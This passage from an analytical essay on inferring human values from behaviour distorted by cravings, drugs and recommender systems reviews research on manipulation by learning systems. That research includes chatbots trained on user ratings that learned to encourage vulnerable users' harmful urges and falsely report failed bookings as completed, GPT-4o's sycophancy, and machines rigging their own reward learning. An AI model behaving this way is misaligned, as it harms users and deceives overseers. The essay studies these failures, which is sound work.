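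Neither study assigned the drugs at random, and doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to such problems anyway. But the urges often appear after treatment starts and fade after it ends, so an observer can infer that the drug caused much of the new gambling. That is a good reason to discount the gambling as evidence of what the patient values, because the drug gave the patient no new information about casinos and no new reason to visit one. The case resembles Dale and Saad's example of a pill that makes people believe baobabs are native to Australia.

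A behaviour caused by a drug may still reflect the patient's values. Parkinson's disease reduces motivation, and unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to have addictions. Suppose a patient gives up the violin as the disease advances and takes it up again on an agonist. The drug caused this behaviour too, but it seems to have restored a value that the disease had suppressed. To treat the two patients differently, an observer needs to know what they cared about before they fell ill and how they regard the change now.

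### Drugs that reduce drinking

GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite, and doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. Researchers began testing them as a treatment for alcohol problems after patients unexpectedly reported losing interest in drinking.

An early trial of one such drug, exenatide, found no overall fall in heavy drinking. According to *Glucagon-like peptide 1 receptor agonists in substance use disorders*, a review of registered trials, the drug did weaken the response to alcohol cues in brain regions involved in reward. A brain scan can therefore show the change expected from a weaker craving while people on average drink as heavily as before.

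The 2025 trial *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* tested low doses of semaglutide against a placebo in 48 people who were not seeking treatment. Compared with the placebo group, those on semaglutide drank less in a laboratory session, reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on just as many days.

A larger trial, *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026), studied 108 people in Copenhagen who had obesity and wanted help with their drinking. Everyone was offered talking therapy. Over 26 weeks, the share of heavy drinking days fell by 41 percentage points with semaglutide and 26 with placebo. NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026) reports that doctors would need to treat 4.3 patients for one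 extra success, compared with at least 7 for approved medicines. Participants wore blindfolds and headphones during injections so that the click of the pen wouldn't reveal their treatment, but stomach upsets, which were more common with semaglutide, may have helped some of them guess.

Results for tablets are more mixed. CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026) reports less daily craving and fewer heavy drinking days in a trial of 50 adults. Hedrih's *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (2026) reports that what appears to be the same trial missed its main target, and that the drug did not eliminate craving measured in the laboratory.

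Suppose a drug cuts someone's heavy drinking from 70 days in 100 to 30. In the model with value R and temptation T, the advantage of drinking over not drinking falls from ln(70/30) to ln(30/70), a drop of 1.7 units. If the drug acts only on temptation, then at least 1.7 units of the original pull were temptation. But if it works by making alcohol nauseating, it has made drinking less pleasant, and the original pull could have been entirely value. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, a 2026 editorial, describes it as unsettled whether the benefit comes from changes in the brain's reward system, weight loss, aversion or some combination. GLP-1 drugs also reduce people's appetite for meals they enjoy and are glad to have eaten, so a desire that weakens on semaglutide isn't necessarily a craving.

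An observer can learn more from the drugs' effects by also considering what people say. Klausen and colleagues' participants had asked for help while they were still drinking heavily, so the drug moved them towards something they already wanted. The 2025 participants had not asked for help, so an observer would have to ask them, both on and off the drug, how they felt about drinking less. If someone preferred to drink less in both states, that would be good evidence that much of their earlier drinking was due to temptation. If they endorsed heavy drinking off the drug and light drinking on it, the brain evidence would give no reason to trust one answer over the other.

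### The same circuits for good and bad habits

Natural and artificial rewards share much of the same brain circuitry. Gambling cues strongly activate the dopamine system in compulsive gamblers, as drug cues do in drug users and food cues do in some binge eaters. Hunger can have similar effects. Starving people dream about food and can barely look away from it, and people born without leptin, a hormone that signals fullness, show strong brain responses to food even after a meal. Nobody would call a starving person's desire hijacked, because the person needs to eat. Brain activation alone doesn't reveal that need, so an observer can't use it alone to tell whether a desire is hijacked.

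A weak response to drug cues is also hard to interpret. Robinson and Berridge argue that drug users may respond less in a scanner because they have learned that drugs aren't available in laboratories. Researchers saw heightened dopamine responses when cocaine users prepared the drug with their usual equipment, but not when the equipment was absent.

Measuring liking wouldn't solve the problem, because liking is not the same as value. The violinist's dull scales may be worth practising, while many people with alcohol use disorder continue to enjoy drinking. A machine that relied on liking alone would favour the drinking over the scales. A growing gap between wanting and liking is a better warning sign, but it can also mislead, since a novelist may feel driven to finish a book that is no longer fun to write.

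### Disease, habit or choice

Researchers also disagree about what addiction is. Klausen and colleagues call alcohol use disorder a chronic, relapsing brain disorder marked by loss of control. Others regard addiction as a learned habit or as a choice like any other, as Becker and Murphy did. Brain researchers also disagree about the mechanism. Some think addicts mainly use drugs to escape withdrawal and other distress, and that their dopamine systems are underactive rather than overreactive. An observer would interpret the same drug use differently depending on which account they accepted.

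| Account | Why the person takes the drug | What an observer would infer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | It seems the best option at the time | The person values taking it |
| Relief from distress | Stopping feels bad | The person values relief, and perhaps not the drug |
| Habit | A cue sets off a well-practised action | Taking it says little about value |
| Sensitised wanting | Cues cause a pull that exceeds the pleasure | Much of the pull is temptation |

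Habit explains some lapses well. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie had just eaten an apple and was recommending apples to a visitor as a way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. But habit explains much less about how drug users find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a price, which takes ingenuity every day. Withdrawal can't fully explain relapse either, because some people relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

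Those who see addiction as a choice point out that addicts often respond to incentives and that many stop without help. Robinson and Berridge accept this but argue that a person can be free to resist each urge and still be unlikely to resist hundreds of them. If someone has a 99 per cent chance of resisting each urge, and the urges are independent, the chance of resisting 200 in a row is about 13 per cent. Robinson and Berridge are defending their own theory, and critics would dispute how often urges are that strong. Still, a record of successful resistance doesn't prove that the eventual lapse expressed a preference.

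Different accounts may also fit different people. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25 to 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted, and they suspect that many people who misuse drugs when young and later stop were never strongly sensitised. Two people who drink the same amount may therefore need different models. Even a correct model doesn't settle whether a willing addict's desire for the drug reflects his genuine values. A sensitised dopamine system could explain why he wants the drug so much, but he might understand that explanation and still be glad that he wants it.

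## When the system shapes the behaviour it learns from

In the cases so far, something other than the observer caused the craving, such as a drug, a casino or the design of an app, and the observer only had to recognise it. A recommender system or a chatbot also influences the behaviour it learns from, so it can create a craving in someone and then record it as a preference.

A system can shape the behaviour it learns from even if nobody intends it to. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* describes a loop in which behaviour supplies data, the data train an algorithm, the algorithm decides what people see, and what they see changes their behaviour. One of its examples is MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few early downloads moved a song up the list,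 where more people noticed it. A handful of songs came to dominate, but a song's popularity varied widely between groups with identical set-ups, and its quality, as measured in a control group, poorly predicted its success. The charts were therefore an unreliable record of taste, because they were in large part the effect of earlier charts.

MusicLab ranked songs by a fixed rule, but a system that chooses its actions to maximise a reward might get more reward by changing people than by serving them as they are.

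### Overriding a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann model this incentive in an appendix to their paper on why behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences. Each state of the person's world has two versions, one without an override and one with it. At the start, a machine chooses between them. If it does nothing, the person follows their usual policy, which the basic model assumes is optimal for their real reward function R. If it overrides the person, it picks a replacement reward function Rᵃ, which the person maximises from then on. An override can represent anything from a manipulative advertisement to forced brain surgery.

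Suppose a machine could override a violinist's behaviour by getting them hooked on a game of tapping coloured squares. The violinist's full policy is to play music without the override and tap squares with it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two planners and two reward functions that might explain this policy. One planner is always rational, while the other is rational only without the override and taps squares by reflex with it. One reward function is the original, R. The other is a "twisted" version that equals R without the override and Rᵃ, which rewards tapping, with it. Three of the four combinations fit the behaviour.

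| Planner | Reward function | Explanation of the tapping | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational everywhere | Twisted | Once hooked, the violinist really values tapping | Yes |
| Rational only without override | Twisted | The machine forces the violinist to tap, which happens to be what they now value | Yes |
| Rational only without override | Original | The violinist still values music, and the machine forces them to tap | Yes |
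| Rational everywhere | Original | None, since this pair predicts that the violinist keeps playing music | No |

Armstrong and Mindermann say a machine overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own policy has high regret. On the third explanation, the violinist's tapping yields far less reward than music would have, so the machine has overridden R. On the first two, the violinist should be tapping. We can therefore use the definition to detect manipulation only after deciding what the person values.

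Now suppose the machine gives the twisted reward function a small probability ε of being the true one. If it leaves the violinist alone, it expects to achieve whatever R yields, since the two reward functions agree there. If it overrides, it expects

ε·V(Rᵃ) + (1 − ε)·V′(R)

where V(Rᵃ) is the most that the replacement can yield and V′(R) is what the new behaviour is worth under the original.

Suppose there are 1,000 steps, each worth at most 1. Music is difficult, so R yields only 5 without interference. Tapping squares is easy, so the replacement reward function yields 1,000, but it has only a 1 per cent chance of being the true one. Even if tapping is worth nothing under R, overriding scores 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which is more than 5. The machine therefore gets the violinist hooked, even though it assigns a 99 per cent probability to this destroying everything the violinist values. Armstrong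 and Mindermann compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward makes up for a tiny probability.

The result depends on the override doing little harm by the original standard. If tapping were worth −10 under R, overriding would score 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the machine would leave the violinist alone. The break-even value for tapping is about −5. But the machine chooses the replacement, so it can search for one that is easy to satisfy and not too harmful. Setting ε to zero would remove the incentive, but it would require assuming that contact with a machine can never change what someone really values.

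The machine has another reason to interfere when people are not fully rational. Suppose the violinist gets distracted and earns only 3 of the possible 5. The machine can then choose R itself as the "replacement" and turn the violinist into a perfect pursuer of their own values, which scores 5 with certainty. By the definition above, leaving the violinist alone would count as an override, because it leaves some regret. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model includes no concept of mental integrity or self-determination. A drinker who asks a doctor for semaglutide might end up with the same regret as one whose household robot slips it into their food, and the model would then treat the two cases alike.

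### Knowing people's weaknesses

How much a system can gain by influencing people depends on what it knows about them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare two kinds of knowledge in a simulated video service. Each day the recommender picks one of 1,000 videos and scores a point if the user watches it to the end. Five features of each video concern things the user values, such as genre and storyline, and five concern tricks such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user finishes the video is

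exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's values, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user gains 10 − 100Δ_R² from watching, compared with zero from doing something else.

Suppose a recommender that maximises completed videos has to choose between two invented videos. The first suits the user's values well (Δ_R² = 0.05), but its tricks are a poor match for the user (Δ_p² = 0.7). The user would finish it 47 per cent of the time and gain 5. The second is a mediocre match on both counts (0.13 each), but the recommender picks it because the user would finish it 77 per cent of the time, even though they would lose 3.

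The simulation gave similar figures. A recommender with information about both its users' values and their weaknesses got them to finish 77 per cent of videos, and left them about 2.4 units worse off than if they had done something else. One that always picked the video closest to their values got them to finish only 46 per cent but left them about 3 units better off. Recommenders that started with only one kind of information were equally good at getting videos watched. The one that started with values did the least harm at first, because it had to offer something people liked, but it became more harmful as it learned their weaknesses. The one that started with weaknesses began by exploiting them as much as it could and improved slightly as it learned what people valued.

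Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowledge of people's irrationality is more dangerous to them than knowledge of their values. The model makes this result hard to avoid because it assumes that tricks are worth nothing to the user and gives the recommender a goal that ignores the user's interests, though most real platforms have a goal somewhat like that. The conclusion is a problem for inferring values by modelling temptation, because a model accurate enough to subtract temptation from behaviour is also accurate enough to exploit it. Gorman and Armstrong would prefer machines to learn values directly, but embarrassment, question wording and rationalised cravings can distort people's answers to direct questions.

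### Preferences that really change

If the third explanation is right, the violinist's real reward function was R throughout. But people's values can change, sometimes because of what others show them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person who evaluates what happens according to their current preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a machine whose actions can alter all three.

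In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently wants never to be shown them, even if he were to become a believer. Once he believed them, he would want always to be shown them, even if he later stopped believing. No course of action is best by both his current preferences and the ones he would have as a believer.

A recommender that maximises total engagement in effect judges each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Showing him the first conspiracy theory scores −100 units, because he hates it, and each later one scores +100, because by then he loves them. From the third step onwards, converting Bob gives a positive total. Carroll and colleagues point out that this kind of influence can look desirable in a different story. If the system played Bob difficult music that he hated at first and later loved,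 many people would call it an education, but the mathematics would be the same.

Judging everything by the person's final preferences makes the incentive stronger, since earlier objections are then ignored. For example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries works better than urging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is sincerely satisfied. Even in a careful interview, she would endorse the preference that the assistant had created.

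### Chatbots trained on approval

Developers often train chatbots by paying people to rate their answers. Ratings from ordinary users are free and bring training closer to a company's commercial goals. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could go wrong with user ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained language models that already had safety training, mainly the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

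In one set of conversations, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Someone who took the ratings as evidence of values would have concluded that these users had wanted encouragement to smoke, when they had been undecided until the chatbot persuaded them. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for every user to enjoy the harmful choice.

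They made another set of conversations more realistic by varying the users. In these, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about urges to take drugs, steal or become violent. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of their urges. Even when this minority was only 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A reviewer who read 50 of these conversations at random would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

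The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples barely reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. For instance, a travel assistant whose booking tool kept failing had learned to tell users that their booking had gone through. When trained with the filter, it instead tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather.

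The experiments show that ordinary training can find people who would reward harmful advice, if such people exist, even when no one designs it to do so. No real users took part, so the experiments can't show how many such people there are.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related failure with real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

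Before release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' positive response. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later called the release a mistake.

People's immediate approval had favoured a model that OpenAI itself judged to be worse for them. The episode lasted only a few days and doesn't show that the update changed anyone's values. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people soon regret, but it would not help Alice, because her satisfaction with her fast food is long-term.

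### What it takes to steer an algorithm

Users can also influence the system by ignoring what they don't want more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out the burden this places on them. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of media use, a reflective part of the user decides whether to engage, and an impulsive part decides for how long. The algorithm optimises for long engagement and updates its estimate of the user's type after each choice.

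One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs hold everyone's attention for longer, and many other users prefer them, so the algorithm plays them by default. To get calm music, the worker has to refuse songs they would enjoy. This is worthwhile only if they look far enough ahead:

effective horizon > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

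Here r is the reward from each kind of music. Someone who gives each step γ times the weight of the one before has an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8. The worker then needs a horizon of more than 5 steps for refusing the singer to be worthwhile. With γ at 0.75, the horizon is only 4. Accepting the singer for ever is worth 8 × 4 = 32, while refusing once and getting calm music from then on is worth 0 + 0.75 × 10 × 4 = 30. The worker therefore keeps listening to the singer, and the algorithm never learns that the worker prefers calm music. If the singer were worth 9, the worker would need a horizon of more than 10 steps. The closer the tempting option is in value to the better one, the longer the horizon the worker needs.

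A button for signalling disinterest can reduce the burden, even though pressing it is a nuisance. Suppose each press subtracts 1 unit of value and the singer's songs hold attention twice as long as calm music. The worker can then press the button and still listen to the singer up to about half the time without making those songs the algorithm's best choice. This is worth about 4 − 1 + 30 = 33, which is more than 32. The required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

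The model assumes that users know exactly what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. Real users would probably find steering harder. The burden also falls most heavily on people who don't look far ahead, and they may well have the most temptation to escape. Shirali mentions a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going with emotional validation while delaying real progress. To get better help later, a client would have to turn down comfort at a time when they may be least able to do so.

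Steering also makes behaviour harder to interpret. The worker who refuses a song gives up something worth 8 units, so an observer who took the refusal at face value would wrongly infer that they disliked the singer.

### Safeguards and their costs

One proposal is to make the system short-sighted. Converting Bob increases the reward only from the third step, so a system that optimises only the next step's reward would not try to convert him. This protects people from slow influence but not from quick influence. Clickbait, for example, is rewarded immediately, and the loss of trust comes later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A short-sighted system is also less useful, since it can't plan a course of lessons.

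Another proposal is to judge the system's actions by the preferences a person had before it arrived. The system then has no direct incentive to make someone easier to please. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and try to reverse any doubts he develops. It can even change people in ways they come to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and continues to do so even after it detects that he loathes it.

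A company could instead learn only from periods without influence, for instance by showing some users random items for a while. This keeps the algorithm's own selections out of the evidence, but those users get weeks of bad recommendations. The periods are also not really free of influence, because a clip chosen at random from a catalogue of tempting clips is still tempting, and cravings that users developed before the experiment may outlast it.

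In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on past records to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then reward the recommender for choices that would also appeal to users under their initial preferences and under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. In a simulation, a recommender that maximised long-run engagement drove users towards preferences that made them more predictable. It scored 7.49 for engagement but −0.08 by the users' initial preferences. Adding the reward for appealing to the baseline preferences lowered engagement to 5.28 and raised the score by initial preferences to 6.21.

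The penalty protects people from having their preferences shifted to suit the platform, but it reduces engagement by about 30 per cent in the simulation. It also applies to good changes, such as a new love of difficult music. Because the method infers preferences by assuming noisy rationality, it will treat a craving the user already has as an initial preference and protect that too.

A more fundamental approach is to fix the learning process in advance, so that the machine can't affect what it will learn. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the problem with a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. A banker's reward is easy to earn and worth 10, while a doctor's is hard to earn and worth 1. If the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother. In a small simulated world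 where both parents would say "doctor", the machine playing the child asked neither and went straight for the money, because without an answer it could still give banking a 50 per cent chance of being right.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the machine's actions can shift what it expects to learn. Preventing this isn't quite enough. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a machine plays at chess, and its goal is to win with that side, but before the toss it can reverse the goal so that it should try to lose. White and Black are still equally likely to be the side that is supposed to win, so the process is unriggable, yet the machine will reverse the goal because losing on purpose is easier. A stronger requirement is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the machine learns only about facts outside its control. "Maximise the reward written in this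 envelope an hour ago" and "Maximise the reward that would have been in this envelope if we had never switched you on" both meet that requirement. "Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour" does not, because the machine can write the note itself.

For a recommender, the equivalent would be to serve the values a viewer would have had without it. This removes the recommender's incentive to create cravings, but someone has to define those values and estimate them for a world that never happened. It also doesn't protect against cravings created by a casino or a rival app. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Protecting the process from the machine therefore makes it harder for people to correct, so the designers have to get a great deal right at the start.

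Finally, Carroll and colleagues themselves propose a rule that lets a system influence people only when every version of them would prefer the result to having no system. The rule permits lessons that both the beginner and the expert would welcome, and it guarantees that no version of the person ends up worse off by their own standards. But it gives a veto to every version the system could bring about, including a Bob who believes in conspiracies and will exist only if the system creates him. A smoker who objects to help whenever the craving strikes could likewise veto the help they ask for every morning. In many situations the rule allows the system only to do nothing, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

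## Deciding how to treat behaviour that stays ambiguous

A deployed recommender has to choose what to show people even when no one knows what they value. Suppose one of its users plays online chess until two in the morning on most nights. The player once set a time limit and then removed it, and says different things about the habit on different days. Five years of records would fit either devotion or compulsion. The system can count these hours in full as evidence of what the player values, give them less weight, discard them, or stay uncertain and choose whatever risks the least harm.

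Counting behaviour in full is reasonable when the distortions are small. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, working paper 2008, journal article 2009) proves that as a person's choices get closer to those of a perfectly consistent chooser, the conclusions of the paper's more cautious method approach those of ordinary revealed preference. A driver whose choice of route depends slightly on the order in which routes are listed needs no special treatment, but the chess player, who would choose very differently at noon and at midnight, probably does.

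### Discarding mistaken choices

Bernheim and Rangel describe each choice by the options available and the conditions under which the person chose. By conditions they mean things that may sway a choice but that tell an outsider nothing about how good the options are, such as the order of a menu, the time of choosing or a number someone has just mentioned. One option counts as better than another only if the person never takes the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. In symbols, x is better than y if

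y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y

Here C(X, d) is what the person is willing to choose from the options X under conditions d, and G is the collection of choice situations that count as evidence.

Suppose the player would pay up to $3 for an evening of chess when asked at noon, and up to $9 when asked at eleven at night. At $2, the chess is better than the money, because the player would buy it at either time. At $10, it is worse. Between $3 and $9, the method leaves the two unranked. The woman with the dial begged for limits and then demanded free access, so the method would leave those unranked too.

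Bernheim and Rangel accept these gaps in order to respect people's choices. They prove that their ranking has no cycles, and that any other ranking that never overrules a counted choice leaves at least as many pairs unranked.

An observer can close some of the gaps by removing choices from G. Bernheim and Rangel defend this most firmly when the person misread the situation, perhaps by overlooking some options or wrongly predicting what would follow. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, see no cars and step into traffic coming from the right. Stepping out is not evidence that these visitors wanted to be hit. In another example, someone chooses one thing when they hear the options described and a different thing when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read easily, the first choice is the better guide. Evidence about perception helps the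 observer decide which choices to keep, but the observer still infers the person's preferences from those choices.

If the chess site hides the clock and the player wrongly thinks it is only midnight, an observer can disregard the choice to keep playing when inferring what the player values. This test gives no reason to disregard that choice if the player knows the time and how they will feel tomorrow, however strongly they are drawn to the game.

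Addiction is a harder case for the test. Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices made near drug cues because they think the cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. Their argument works best if a craving is a false forecast. If people can want a drug without expecting to enjoy it, as Robinson and Berridge argue, it is less clear that they have misjudged anything.

The method also depends on what counts as a condition. Bernheim and Rangel don't treat hunger as one, because food really is worth more to a hungry person. The record of choices doesn't show whether a craving is more like hunger or more like the dark room. If it resembles hunger, a cigarette during a craving is a different good from a cigarette without one, and a smoker who takes only the first is consistent. If it resembles the dark room, the same choice is suspect.

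Letting people decide which of their own choices should count may not resolve the ambiguity, because they would have to decide in advance, away from the temptation. Bernheim and Rangel object that a choice made away from temptation can't show that such choices are the better guide. Asking which of those decisions should count raises the same question about each further decision, without end, much like the regress Watson found in Frankfurt's higher-order desires. Following the person's most frequent choice is no safer, since they may see most clearly under rare conditions. A gambler who adds up a year's losses every January may understand the habit better on that day than during the rest of the year.

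### Reducing the weight of a craving

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the theorem about behaviour and preferences, gives people's views about their own desires a much larger role. In a research agenda first published in 2019, he proposes combining everything a person wants at a given time, including what they want to want, into a single utility function, which scores every possible outcome. Conflicting desires mostly stay in the total, with different weights.

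Armstrong's approach starts from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons a person makes in their own mental model of a situation, changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. Examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor, and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. Like the poker player's algorithm, partial preferences are features of how a person thinks, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to them. Armstrong acknowledges that calling these features preferences is a normative assumption. The approach also requires finding out what "rich" corresponds to in a brain, and Armstrong suggests looking for internal variables that reliably predict the matching facts in the world.

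People have very few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so an observer needs a way to bring out the others. *One-step hypothetical preferences* describes short interventions, such as a question from a friend or something on a television in the background, that make a person consider a comparison without changing them much. The person has to think about the comparison but doesn't have to answer. Each intervention must also be the first in its period, perhaps a week, so that earlier ones can't have affected the reaction. Since nobody can ask someone thousands of first questions, a machine would have to estimate how the person would have reacted to each.

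Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines repeatedly asking someone what they would pay for a small violin. The answers scatter around an average of about 5.5, and they vary between morning, midday and evening and with whether the description includes the word "handmade". An observer could use the average, decide that the person judges best in the evening, or treat the effect of "handmade" as a passing reaction to a pleasant word. Which interpretation is right depends partly on what the person thinks about being swayed in these ways.

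Armstrong expects an observer to get one or two answers before the questions change the person's attitude to the violin. One reader asked why this should make the later answers unreliable and not the earlier ones, since people usually judge better after more thought. The objection has some force if the aim is to infer considered values, which by definition come after reflection. But Armstrong wants to capture the person as they are now, and accepts that a selfish or bigoted person will end up with a selfish or bigoted utility function.

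Next, Armstrong would weight each partial preference by its intensity. He would group similar preferences together, lower the weights of those about situations far outside ordinary life, and remove those that depend on false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy, he would remove the wish for the date but keep the wish to be happy. Adding up the remaining preferences should often produce a compromise, such as charity work and aggressive online games for someone with both kind and violent impulses.

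Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights. *Full toy model for preference learning* illustrates this with a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot also has some weaker preferences about where objects lie on a conveyor belt, and a meta-preference that only the bins should matter. The meta-preference lowers the weights of the conveyor-belt preferences. Since weights can't be negative, it removes them altogether. The rule is

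new weight = the larger of (old weight − strength of the opposing meta-preference) and 0

Suppose a smoker's craving has a weight of 10, their wish to stay healthy has a weight of 6, and they also have a meta-preference against the craving.

| Strength of the meta-preference | Craving afterwards | Wish to stay healthy | What the total favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Smoking |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | Smoking |
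| 5 | 5 | 6 | Not smoking |
| 12 | 0 | 6 | Not smoking, and the craving no longer counts |

A meta-preference with a strength of 2 does not override the preference it opposes, and Armstrong intends this. A vague wish to live up to some formal standard shouldn't override a deep love for a particular person. This partly protects people whose second-order desires come from a strict upbringing. If someone's attraction to their own sex has a weight of 10 and their shame about it has a strength of 3, the attraction keeps a weight of 7.

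But shame can be much stronger than that. With a strength of 12, it would erase the attraction just as the craving was erased, because the arithmetic treats shame and good judgement the same way. The method can recover if the person also wishes they were less ashamed. If that wish has a strength of 8, the shame falls to 4 and the attraction recovers to 6. Someone who has never questioned their upbringing would not have this wish, so the method could not correct for their shame.

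The result also depends on when the observer measures the craving. Suppose the craving has a weight of 10 for three hours in the evening and 2 for the other 13 waking hours. Its average over the waking day is 3.5, so the wish to stay healthy outweighs it without help from a meta-preference. Armstrong notes that measuring over a short period gives too much influence to momentary urges, while measuring over a longer one gives a person's values more time to drift and others more time to manipulate them.

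### Preferences and models of people

Charlie Steiner, another researcher on value learning, replied that the utility function Armstrong wants belongs to the machine's model of the person, not to the person. He argued that a human being is a collection of atoms, and that we can talk about what it prefers only after choosing a simpler description that includes wants and beliefs. Once designers have settled on a model and a procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. In Steiner's view, the task is to model people as they want to be modelled.

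Armstrong answered that people lack *consistent* preferences, and that a machine should look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions. Their views are closer than this exchange suggests, since Armstrong also describes the utility function as something we construct rather than discover. They differ more over meta-preferences. Steiner points out that people often describe how to reason about their values in ways that would be disastrous for a machine to follow.

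Models that predict the same behaviour can have different practical consequences. One model of the smoker contains a single desire, for nicotine, with a weight of 10. Another contains a desire for nicotine with a weight of 6 and a desire to stand outside with colleagues with a weight of 4. Both predict that the smoker goes out at eleven, but a meta-preference against nicotine with a strength of 12 removes the only desire in the first model and leaves the desire for company in the second.

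If Steiner is right, an observer can't ask whether the chess player's habit is a passion independently of any model. But the observer can still ask whether the player would endorse the habit after informed reflection, and be unsure of the answer.

Armstrong also expects people to reject a machine's account of what they really want simply because a machine produced it. Armstrong has suggested involving them in building the account, or having the machine subtly shift their preferences towards it, provided the account is safe. A reader objected that people would trust the machine less if they discovered that it had shifted their preferences. The shift would also make their agreement worthless as evidence that the account was correct.

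### Acting without knowing

Suppose the observer puts the chance that the player would endorse the habit at 30 per cent. Suppressing a real passion would cost the player 10 units of value, and feeding a compulsion would cost 4. For simplicity, feeding a passion and suppressing a compulsion cost nothing. Then

expected cost of feeding = 0.7 × 4 = 2.8

expected cost of suppressing = 0.3 × 10 = 3

Feeding the habit is slightly better, even though the habit is more likely to be a compulsion than a passion. The two options are equally good when the chance that it is a passion is 4/(4 + 10), or about 29 per cent. Small changes in the numbers can change which option is better.

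| Change from the original numbers | Expected cost of feeding | Expected cost of suppressing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 3 | Feed |
| Chance of a passion is 25 per cent | 3 | 2.5 | Suppress |
| Chance of a passion is 50 per cent | 2 | 5 | Feed |
| Feeding a compulsion costs 5 | 3.5 | 3 | Suppress |
| Suppressing a passion costs 20 | 2.8 | 6 | Feed |

No existing test could tell 25 per cent from 30 per cent. When the answer depends on such a small difference, looking for a third option makes more sense than refining the estimate.

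Asking first is one such option. If the player's answer were certain to be right, the system would avoid both errors, so asking would be worth up to 2.8 units. If the answer is right 80 per cent of the time, following it has an expected cost of

0.7 × 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.16

so asking is worth it if the question itself costs less than 1.64 units. At 60 per cent accuracy the figure drops to 0.48, which an annoying interruption could easily exceed.

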